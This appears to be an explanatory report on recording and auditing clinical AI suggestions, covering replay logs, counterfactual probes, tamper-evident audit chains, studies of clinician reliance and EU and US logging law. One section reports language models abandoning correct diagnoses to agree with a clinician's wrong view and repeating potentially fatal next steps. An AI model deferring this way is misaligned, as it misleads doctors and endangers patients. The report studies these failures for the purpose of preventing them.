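The search also does not show that the models took their claims from the guidelines. GPT-4o mini had generated the questions from those guidelines, so a model that answered correctly from memory would often make claims that the guidelines support. A copied quote shows that the model used the page for the quote, but the model could have produced the claim without it. For the aspirin advice, a tester could remove every passage that mentions the twelfth week and ask again. If the model still gave the week, it would not have needed the guideline for that detail.

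## What must be recorded so that a suggestion can be replayed?

Every probe described so far starts from the exact text that the model received. In an experiment, the tester writes that text, but after a real consultation it is available only if the hospital's software saved it. How much the software needs to save depends on what a reviewer later wants to do.

### Reconstruct, rerun or reproduce

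The least demanding aim is to reconstruct what the model received, what it returned and what the doctor did next, which doesn't require rerunning the model. To learn how likely the suggestion was, or to run a counterfactual probe, the reviewer has to rerun the model many times and look at the distribution of answers. The most demanding aim is to reproduce the original output token for token.

In the table, tool calls are requests the model makes to other software, such as a search engine or a dose calculator. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training.

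| What to save | To reconstruct the event | To rerun for a distribution | To reproduce the output exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt, with standing instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient data as retrieved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text and version of each document | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same weights |
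| Temperature and similar settings | Helpful | Yes | Yes |
| Seed | No | No | Yes |
| Serving software and hardware | No | Helpful | Yes |
| Output | Yes | For comparison | For comparison |
| Doctor's edits and final decision | Yes | No | No |

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates three levels of reproducibility and recommends naming the level before the run. Statistical reproducibility, which is enough for a counterfactual probe, requires a summary figure, such as the share of runs that suggest amoxicillin, to stay within a stated interval. Task-level reproducibility lets the wording change as long as the result, such as the drug and dose, stays within a stated tolerance. Bitwise replay requires identical tokens and matters mainly for tracing software faults and for forensic audits.

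### A MedLog record for the pneumonia patient

Noori and colleagues' MedLog protocol divides a record into nine fields. The table shows invented entries for all nine, based on the version of the pneumonia case in which the model suggests amoxicillin and the patient later has a severe reaction.

| Field | What it holds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifiers, times, server and protocol version | Event E1, run R1; 3 March, 10:14:05; chart read at 10:14:03; server P2; MedLog 1.0 |
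| Model instance | Model, version and any database it searched | Model M, version 2.1, as requested and as reported by the provider; guideline index, build 41 |
| User identity | The software that made the call and, if possible, the person behind it | Prescribing assistant 3.2, opened by Dr. A |
| Target identity | The patient or claim that the output concerns | Patient 0417 |
| Inputs | Prompt, instructions and relevant settings | Full prompt: standing instructions, notes with "Allergies: penicillin", guideline excerpt, question; temperature 0.7; no seed |
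| Internal artifacts | Retrieved text, tool calls, reasoning traces, confidence estimates | Search for "pneumonia, adult, low severity"; excerpt saved word for word, ending after the first-choice drug |
| Outputs | What the software showed the user | "Amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day for five days", with a sentence about follow-up |
| Outcomes | Later actions and events | 3 March: doctor deleted the follow-up sentence and prescribed the drug; 10 March: severe allergic reaction |
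| User feedback | Ratings and comments | 10 March: "The allergy was in the notes" |

The software builds this record from several messages. It sends the first when the call begins; this message creates the identifier E1 and contains the first five fields. Later messages refer to E1 and add the artifacts, the output, the outcomes and the feedback. Noori and colleagues chose this design so that a record exists even if the call fails, and so that a reaction that comes a week later can still be added.

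Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, an early technical description of the messages, links them differently. Each message has its own event identifier, and two optional fields, a shared run identifier and a pointer to a parent event, connect it to the others. A hospital that uses this version should require at least one of these fields, or its reviewers may be unable to tell which prompt produced an output.

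A record can follow the protocol and still be useless for replay. Retrieved documents belong in the optional artifacts field, so if that field is left out, the guideline page will be missing unless the software saves the complete prompt. The protocol allows a minimal version, intended for clinics with little infrastructure, that contains only the header, model and outputs. It also allows pointers in place of content, as in the Bern intensive care unit, where each record pointed to cells in a database. If a nurse later corrects the allergy entry, the pointer leads to the corrected value unless the database keeps old versions.

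### Changing one field

The reviewer sees in the record that the allergy was in the prompt, but the guideline excerpt stops before the list of alternatives for people with a penicillin allergy. The model may have chosen amoxicillin because it was the only drug in the excerpt.

1. Copy the recorded prompt and settings into a new run that refers back to R1, and leave the original record as it is.
2. Rerun the unchanged prompt 20 times.
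3. Replace the excerpt with the complete NICE page, keep everything else, and run that version 20 times.
4. Run a third version 20 times, with an excerpt that is as long as the complete page but still lacks the alternatives.

Suppose the model suggests amoxicillin in 14 runs with the original excerpt, 13 with the longer excerpt and 1 with the complete page. Then the missing alternatives, not the length of the text, explain most of the dangerous suggestions. The hospital should change how its software splits guidelines into excerpts, but it should also worry that the model suggests penicillin for an allergic patient whenever a page omits the alternatives.

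If the unchanged prompt never produced amoxicillin in 20 runs, the reviewer would find the original suggestion harder to explain. The model might have changed since March, or the suggestion might have been a rare one. A model that suggests amoxicillin in 14 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of never suggesting it in 20 runs.

### Branching from a recorded conversation

A doctor may exchange several messages with a model before it suggests a drug. To find out whether one message affected the suggestion, a reviewer can keep every turn up to that point, change the message and regenerate the reply. The model's earlier replies have to stay as recorded, because regenerating them would change the conversation in more than one place. The reviewer also regenerates the reply to the unchanged message, so that both replies being compared are new.

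Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, did this with 482 simulated conversations about mental health. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. It held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots and rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. The researchers branched each eligible conversation at the first reply that scored 7 or more.

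In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before a concerning reply to make it calmer, then regenerated the reply. In the other, they kept the user's message, replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Both changes made the next reply less concerning (p < 0.001). The test statistics imply an average drop of about 1.7 standard deviations of the paired differences after the calmer user message, and 0.4 after the safer reply. The benefit of the safer reply was still detectable over five further replies, at an estimated 0.41 points on the ten-point scale.

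It was important to regenerate both branches because the researchers had selected replies for being unusually bad. A second attempt would probably have been milder even without any change. If they had compared the new reply with the recorded one, they would have attributed that improvement to the rewrite.

However, the study had no benign edit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote every replacement message, so a change of style could explain some of the effect. Style more plausibly explains the small effect of the safer reply than the large effect of the calmer user message. The automated ratings are also imperfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, which determined the branching points, correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, slightly above the 0.41 between two clinicians. The findings apply to conversations that had already gone wrong, with eight of the nine chatbots. Weilnhammer and colleagues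 left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it had produced only two eligible conversations.

The simulated user could respond to the chatbot's safer reply, but the doctor's next message in a hospital log responds to the original reply and may make no sense after a different one. A reviewer can therefore regenerate one reply from the log with confidence, but continuing the conversation requires a person or another model to play the doctor.

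### Why the same record may give a different answer

Most hospitals reach a model through a provider's servers, and the provider can withdraw or update it without notice. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on software that records AI agents, argues that rerunning such a model later is a new experiment, not a reproduction. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) warns that a replication with the same model identifier may still give different outputs if the hosted model or its infrastructure has changed. That study's published files omit the raw prompts and responses, so outsiders can check its calculations but cannot replay its runs.

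Documents change too. If the replay searches the guideline index again, it may fetch a newer page or a different excerpt. The reviewer should therefore supply the saved text and skip the search.

When a model makes several tool calls, software can replay them by returning the recorded result at each step. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tool does this and stops with an error if the replay departs from the record. This safeguard is sensible, but it can cut a probe short. If the reviewer deletes the allergy and the model responds by searching for something new, there is no recorded result. The reviewer then has to run the search live, against a saved copy of the index if one exists.

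Even an unchanged model can give different outputs for the same input at temperature 0. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A server may change the order depending on how many requests it is processing together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

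*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often a replayed model takes the same action instead of assuming that it will. In its tests, a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), an earlier paper on Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tool, an exact rerun needs the same weights, data, software package and computing environment. Even then, the output is certain to match only if the original run was deterministic. A hospital that wants exact replay will probably need a model whose weights it can store.

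### What provider fingerprints reveal

Some providers return a fingerprint with each answer, which is a code identifying the server configuration that produced it. If fingerprints explained why answers vary, a reviewer could use them to check whether a replay had the same set-up as the original. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether fingerprints explain the variation. They gave three hosted models 150 tasks that required calling the right software function with the right details, and ran each task ten times at temperature 0.

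The last two columns give the standard deviation of the difference in score between two runs of the same task, in percentage points.

| Model | Tasks whose score ever changed | Fingerprints seen | Same fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 150 | 11 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 150 | 8 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 150 | 1 | 11 | no data |

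A matching fingerprint does not guarantee the same answer. Runs with the same fingerprint differed at least as much as runs with different fingerprints, and Gemini's scores changed even though its fingerprint never did.

The evidence that a changed fingerprint is harmless is much weaker. Judging by the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, only one of its 1,500 scores differed from the rest. The audit also could not have detected the effect of a model update, because its software was set to stop if the provider reported a different model. And it scored each call as right or wrong, so it would have missed most changes of wording in a clinical answer. Saving the fingerprint takes almost no effort, but a better check is to rerun a fixed set of recorded cases every week and investigate when the answers shift by more than the instability floor.

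The audit's main claim is that harmless changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a label, caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns. That ratio divides the spread of individual scores by the spread of averages over 150 tasks. If individual scores are used for both, the published figures imply ratios of about 1 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.7 for Gemini and 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. For some models, then, software that rebuilds a prompt from a template can change the answer just by changing the spacing, which is a good reason to save the exact text.

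### Detecting changes to the record

After a patient comes to harm, someone may be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different code. In the scheme that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, each entry's code depends on its own content and on the code before it. With eᵢ for the content of entry i and hᵢ for its code,

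hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first entry has no earlier code to include, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. The codes in the example are invented and have four characters, while real ones have 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt with "Allergies: penicillin" | GENESIS | 7f3a |
| 2 | Output: amoxicillin | 7f3a | c21e |
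| 3 | Doctor prescribes amoxicillin | c21e | 09bd |

If someone changes entry 1 to "Allergies: none", its code becomes, say, 5d80. Entry 2 still contains 7f3a, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, found that this protection added tens of microseconds per entry, and the software detected every alteration in 2,000 randomized trials.

Those trials altered a finished log without recalculating the later codes. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that an administrator who controls both the log and the checking program can change entry 1 and recalculate every later code so that the new chain passes. Deleting the last entries is even easier. The checking program in *PerceptFence* (2026) accepts a shortened log, and even an empty one, because the remaining links are all valid.

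The hospital can solve both problems by regularly giving the latest code and the number of entries to someone outside its technical team. If that person holds the code 09bd and the count of three, nobody can rewrite or shorten the log up to that point unnoticed. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for a clinical audit log, includes a field for this purpose. It also stores hashes of the retrieved patient data and the proposed action. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is authentic, but nobody can recover the text from it, so the hospital has to keep the text as well.

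A log with an intact chain can still contain false input. If a clerk entered the penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's chart, the log will contain the same mistake. The record can also be incomplete. If the software logged the notes before shortening them to fit the prompt, the log may contain an allergy line that the model never received. Saving the text just before sending it to the model avoids this second problem.

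Whole calls can also be missing from the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tool lets the AI agent continue by default when recording fails, and Noori and colleagues advise that logging should never delay an alert or a treatment. That is the right priority for patients, but a hash chain cannot reveal calls that were never recorded. A hospital can look for missing calls by comparing the number of records with the number of calls on the provider's bill.

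### Sampled logs and reasoning traces

Detailed traces take up a lot of storage, so MedLog lets hospitals collect them for only some calls, either at random or when something looks risky. If a hospital traces a random 5 percent of calls, a reviewer has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a trace for any particular suggestion. Even if the same fault caused ten harmful suggestions, the chance that at least one has a trace is only about 40 percent.

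Collecting traces when a case looks risky helps if the warning signs are known in advance. The amoxicillin suggestion would probably not have triggered collection, since the drug and dose are standard for pneumonia. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that such sampling favors cases already recognized as unusual and can miss faults that develop slowly. They also note that the log will omit questions staff ask a chatbot on their own phones. A reasonable compromise is to save the complete prompt, settings and output for every call and sample only the bulkier material.

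The record may include a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its answer. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose logging every reasoning step so that clinicians can later review why the system made a suggestion. They describe a design without a prototype, and they expect too much of such a log. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a trace can influence the answer, but the model also has the whole prompt available while it writes the answer and may use details that the trace never mentions.

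Suppose the trace in the pneumonia record reads, "The guideline lists only amoxicillin, so I will suggest it." This supports the reviewer's theory about the shortened excerpt, but the 20 runs with the complete page are the actual test. If the hospital runs the model itself, the reviewer can also replace that sentence in the trace with "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and let the model continue from there. If the drug changes, the sentence can affect the answer; otherwise, the model was probably relying on something else.

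### Linking the record to the patient's chart

A clinician who reads the chart a year later needs to know that a model contributed to the prescription and where to find the record. Many health systems exchange charts in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which has two suitable types of entry. An AuditEvent describes an event in a computer system, including when it happened, who or what was involved and which data it concerned. A Provenance entry describes where part of the chart came from, such as the people, software and documents behind a prescription.

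Noori and colleagues suggest tying MedLog records to FHIR entries such as AuditEvent, Patient and Practitioner. In the pneumonia case, an AuditEvent could record the call to the model at 10:14, with the prescribing assistant and Dr. A as participants and the patient's notes as the data. A Provenance entry attached to the prescription could name Dr. A as its author, the model as a contributor and the guideline excerpt as a source. Listing the excerpt as a source would mean only that it was in the prompt, and a removal test would be needed to establish that it influenced the suggestion.

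Neither type of entry has a dedicated field for a temperature, a seed or a prompt of several thousand words. Both should therefore include the identifier E1, so that a reviewer who starts from the prescription can find the full record and replay the suggestion.

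## Do records and displayed sources help people catch bad suggestions?

A complete record lets people investigate a suggestion, but someone first has to notice that it needs investigating. In the pneumonia case, the doctor prescribed amoxicillin although the allergy was in the notes, and nobody opened the record until the patient had reacted. Hospitals have mostly used such records to find faults that recur across many patients. To learn whether people catch a single bad suggestion, researchers have had to compare the advice with what the clinician did next.

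### What four hospitals learned from their logs

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog at four sites. Only the one in San Diego used a language model.

| Site | Model and task | Duration | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Decision trees that warn of organ failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Neural network that reads pulse waveforms and warns of severe tetanus | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
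| San Diego | Language model that answers questions for reports on sepsis care | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Commercial model that predicts missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

Staff in Bern had reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and the records showed that 16.5 percent of all alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those whose circulation or breathing later failed, so they did little to identify who was in danger. The hospital stopped sending them to doctors. Patients get close attention in that hour anyway, but the system no longer warns doctors if a patient deteriorates during it.

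The records also show the size of the fault mentioned earlier, in which the predicted risk fell as laboratory results aged, even in patients who soon deteriorated. In those patients, the average prediction was 0.18 when the last lactate measurement (a blood test that helps to detect failing circulation) was under 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Nobody at the bedside had noticed the fault, and a doctor could easily mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient. Researchers had looked for this problem during development and found only a minor effect, but their test left out periods with missing lactate or blood pressure readings.

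Records are less conclusive about how alarms affect doctors. In Bern, 74 percent of cases had a new lactate test within four hours after an alarm, and 60 percent did in comparison periods. The doctors may have been responding to the alarm, or they may have seen for themselves that the patient was getting worse.

The New York log was large enough to expose an error in predictions for evening appointments, which made up only 0.07 percent of the records. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7 percent of these appointments, but they missed 58.5 percent. In the Vietnamese log, the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50 percent, so those records alone cannot show the cases of worsening tetanus that the model missed.

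In San Diego, the software sent the language model the same questions about a patient's chart several times. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4 percent of the time on average, which implies an instability floor of about 4.6 percent. On whether the patient had severe sepsis, agreement was 88.4 percent, so the floor was almost 12 percent. Answers that agree can still be wrong. The system reported on care that patients had already received, so doctors had no treatment suggestions to accept or reject.

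### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

Evidence about treatment advice comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In 2024 these officers could press a button in the electronic record to get advice from GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had pressed the button, and published the results in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (*Nature Health*, March 2026).

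A panel of Kenyan physicians judged that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of visits. But in 115 visits (7.8 percent) they found actively harmful recommendations, 37 of which they rated as major safety concerns. In 917 visits (62 percent), the officers changed nothing in their notes in response to the advice. Follow-up reviews of the harmful cases found no resulting patient injuries.

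Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58 percent) appeared at least partly in the officer's final notes. The officers' initial notes contained a safety problem in 547 visits, and the advice led them to reduce the risk in only 118 (22 percent). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

The comparison may exaggerate how readily the officers accepted bad advice. The researchers audited the cases flagged as major and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. Officers who kept their original plan after good advice counted as ignoring it, but they could also count as adopting harmful advice if the advice had endorsed an error in that plan. Reluctance to change the notes could therefore produce both percentages. Counting only the harmful recommendations that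 were absent from the initial notes would be fairer.

That analysis requires a log that keeps the notes as they were before the officer asked for advice. The review depended on several logged items like this.

| Saved item | What reviewers need it for |
|---|---|
| Notes before the request | To tell whether the risk was already there |
| Prompt sent to the model | To see what the model knew, including the officer's own diagnosis and plan |
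| Every answer, with its time | To match each answer to later changes, since the 1,469 visits produced 1,880 answers |
| Final notes and prescriptions | To see which recommendations the officer used |
| Follow-up visits and incident reports | To find out whether a patient came to harm |

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* explains that officers could choose among four prompts. The choice matters because the safety review covered only the most detailed one. Reviewers attributed a change to the model only if it matched something in the answer and departed from the initial notes. This rule is sensible, but if an officer had already decided to order a test and had not typed it before the model suggested it, reviewers would wrongly attribute the order to the model.

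A later version of the tool gave advice automatically. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in the same 16 clinics to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 percent in the group without. Adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

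Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. They rated the advice as safe in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe in 42. But they judged the officer's decision whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those decisions concerned safe advice, since only 82 alerts were rated neutral or unsafe. In these clinics, officers failed to make full use of sound advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

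### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Unlike the Kenyan tool, many clinical systems retrieve guidelines for their answers and display their sources so that the doctor can check the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own.

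The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the system was right at first.

| Starting point | Desirable response | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | Switch to the system's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
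| Physician right, system wrong | Keep the original answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported the system's answer were much more likely to defer to it, whether it was right or wrong. The lower row is based on only 48 decisions. Its confidence intervals, 17 to 53 percent and 79 to 100 percent, are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the gap's true size is uncertain.

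The result also does not prove that citations caused the deference. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random or include a group that saw the answers without them. Physicians rated the cited passages after seeing the answer, and those who already doubted their own answers may have rated the passages more generously and been readier to switch. Rating a passage as supportive just before the final decision may also have led some to switch for consistency.

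When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supportive citation, the system was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise. In the remaining 7 percent, checking the source may make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians may not have distinguished a passage on the right subject from one that establishes the answer. For the pneumonia patient, a NICE passage listing amoxicillin as the first choice for low-severity disease would look like support, although it does not address her allergy.

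The experiment made checking easier than it would be in a clinic, because software highlighted the relevant sentences and physicians had to rate every passage before continuing. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed 12 clinicians working through invented cases with less guidance. The clinicians tended to use language models to look up facts or confirm what they already thought, often scanning the answer for one confirming detail before moving on. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a displayed source does little to help a doctor who reads this way catch a bad suggestion.

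Even careful reading cannot reveal whether a citation is faithful, which takes a removal test.

### When the doctor's opinion shapes the answer

Doctors often tell a model what they think before asking for its view. If the model then agrees, the agreement looks like a second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how independent that opinion is. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked for a list of possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions:

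- The model received only the case.
- It also received an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's next steps.
- It received the same list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

The researchers ran every case 20 times in each condition on 21 configurations of eight models. In the prompt, they told the models to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

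The expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from copying, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. The misleading reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The effect ranged from a 29.8-point drop for GPT-4o to almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro.

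Both the helpful and the misleading reasoning added a clinician's list to the prompt, so the extra text alone cannot explain their opposite effects. But the misleading version changed both the diagnoses and the next steps, so the experiment cannot show which change did more harm.

The models also repeated misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. On average, they repeated 32.1 percent of these steps in at least one of the 20 runs, but only 5.3 percent in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the steps that appear in most runs would therefore remove much of the danger, but it would also remove about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps. It would do less for GPT-4o, which repeated 29.6 percent of the potentially fatal steps in most runs.

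In a further experiment, the clinician disputed the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o changed to the right diagnosis in every run in which it had first been wrong, but it also changed from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one in 97 percent of runs, so a clinician learns almost nothing from its agreement. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 changed its diagnosis in about 27 percent of runs when the clinician's argument was correct and in about 6 percent when it was wrong. Its agreement is more informative, but it often kept a wrong diagnosis when the clinician was right.

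These results suggest removing the clinician's opinion from the saved prompt and asking again, a probe that any hospital that saves its prompts can run. Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia case had typed a plan along with the question. The counts in the table are invented.

| Sentence before "What do you suggest?" | Amoxicillin, of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| "I was going to give amoxicillin." (original) | 16 |
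| None | 5 |
| "I will write the prescription this morning." | 6 |
| "I was going to give doxycycline." | 1 |

The neutral sentence controls for the presence of an extra sentence. It makes little difference, so the doctor's plan evidently accounts for most of the amoxicillin suggestions. The 5 suggestions that remain without the plan are a separate fault, because the patient is allergic whatever the doctor intended.

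The reviewer should remove opinions but keep facts. If the doctor wrote "I was going to give amoxicillin, because her old reaction was only nausea", the nausea is clinical information and should stay in every version. Opinions can also appear elsewhere in the prompt, such as in a previous doctor's diagnosis. The Kenyan tool sent the officer's notes to the model, so some of its harmful endorsements may have just repeated the officer's own plan. Rerunning those cases without the plan would test this.

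A doctor can avoid much of the problem by asking the model for its suggestion before telling it their own view. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that agree too easily. The doctor could still write down a provisional plan beforehand, as the physicians in the dermatology study did, provided the software keeps it out of the prompt. The log would then contain two independent opinions and show whether the doctor changed the plan. When the prompt has to include the doctor's view, it may help to add that the doctor is unsure of it, which helped the three models Lopez and colleagues tried it on.

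### Reviewing one disputed suggestion

Suppose a pharmacist questions the amoxicillin before the patient takes it. The pharmacist and doctor should change the prescription at once, since rerunning the model can't make the drug safe for her. The review that follows covers why the model suggested it and whether other patients are at risk. The steps in the table are based on the studies above, and the times are rough estimates.

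| Step | What the reviewer does | Runs | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Checks which notes, guideline text and opinions the model received, and what the doctor changed | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Rerun | Runs the saved prompt unchanged and counts the amoxicillin suggestions | 20 | 10 minutes |
| Targeted probes | Removes the doctor's opinion in one version and restores the full guideline page in another, with a benign edit to match each | 80 | 45 minutes |
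| Clinical judgment | Asks two clinicians to assess the case separately | 0 | 40 minutes |

The review takes 100 runs and a little under two hours of staff time, and the staff would cost much more than the computing. In the Kenyan safety review, a call to the model cost about half a US cent with prompts averaging 670 tokens, so 100 calls would cost about 50 cents. A chart of 80,000 characters, like those in Turk's cancer study, is about 30 times as long as those prompts, so 100 calls would cost no more than about $16 at the same prices.

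Twenty runs per version are enough to detect a large effect. A fall from 16 amoxicillin suggestions to 5 would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.001), but a fall from 14 to 8 could well be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). If the true rates were 70 and 40 percent, the reviewer would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The two clinicians should first judge the case from the recorded notes, without seeing the model's answer, because they are as open to influence as the physicians in the dermatology study. They then look at the suggestion and the probes and decide whether the suggestion was acceptable. The probes cannot determine this, because a model may suggest the same wrong drug in all 100 runs, or suggest a suitable one only because the doctor had mentioned it.

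The result should lead to a specific repair. If the doctor's opinion was responsible, the hospital can change the software to ask for the model's view first. If the shortened guideline was responsible, the hospital can change how the software selects excerpts. If neither edit alone makes a difference, the reviewer should try both together, as with the two allergy entries.

No hospital could review every harmful suggestion this way. The Kenyan officers used the tool in 36,670 consultations in three months. If 7.8 percent of the answers contained harmful advice, reviewing the almost 2,900 cases would take more than 5,000 hours. Reviewing only the disputed suggestions is feasible, but it misses harmful ones that clinicians accept without question. Agweyu and colleagues found the 67 adopted recommendations only because their panel read a random sample, so a hospital needs to sample undisputed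 cases too.

None of these studies gave clinicians counterfactual probes during care, so they cannot show whether doctors would be more likely to reject a bad suggestion if they saw that the model's answer depended on their own opinion. A probe could also mislead doctors, as a citation can. For example, a note that the answer "stayed the same in 20 reruns" might make a consistently wrong suggestion look well tested. A trial would need to include wrong suggestions that the probes do not flag, and to measure separately how often doctors accept good advice and reject bad advice.

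## What does the law require to be recorded, and for how long?

None of the main EU or US rules on AI and health records expressly requires a hospital to save the full prompt, the retrieved text and the model version for each call, so a hospital can comply with them and still be unable to replay a suggestion. The EU's logging duties for clinical AI haven't taken effect yet.

| Rule | What it covers | Retention period | What a replay may lack |
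|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months | Prompt, retrieved text and model version |
| HIPAA audit controls | Activity in systems that hold electronic health data | None stated | Prompt, retrieved text and model version |
| HIPAA documentation rule | Security policies and other required written records | Six years | Everything about the individual call |
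| FDA guidance on decision support | What a clinician needs in order to review a recommendation | None stated | A saved copy of what the clinician saw |
| US certification rules for health software | How developers built and tested predictive tools | None for individual calls | Everything about the individual call |

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks, following the system's performance after its sale, and monitoring its day-to-day operation.

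Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It gives no equivalent list for a system that suggests drugs.

It is therefore debatable whether Article 12 implicitly requires the prompt to be logged. It is hard to identify a dangerous drug suggestion without knowing what the model received, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* interprets the article as calling for a log that can identify inputs that cause unwanted behavior. But legislators expressly required input data to be logged for biometric systems and not for clinical ones, so a developer could argue that times, users and error codes are enough.

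*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) goes further, arguing that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The Kenyan safety review supports the practical point, since reviewers needed the officers' notes from before and after the advice. But the paper's conclusion about Article 12 is a legal argument, not a ruling.

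*Article 19*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider, usually the company that sells the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, such as hospitals, for logs under their control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override both periods.

Six months would be long enough for the pneumonia patient, who reacted within a week, but could be too short for a missed cancer that doctors discover a year later. The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but this describes the system and does not show what the model received about one patient.

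Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act may help a hospital find out which model version it is using. It requires the company that sells the clinical system and the company that supplies its language model to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. A hospital could ask its vendor to use that agreement to obtain version numbers and notice of updates, though the article doesn't mention either.

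### Which clinical systems, and from when?

A medical device is high-risk under the Act if an outside body must assess it before sale and it either is an AI system or contains one as a safety component. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this covers most AI-enabled devices, including decision-support software. EU device law generally requires an outside assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the pneumonia assistant would probably be high-risk. A general chatbot that a doctor opens on a phone may not be, because its maker does not sell it for a medical purpose.

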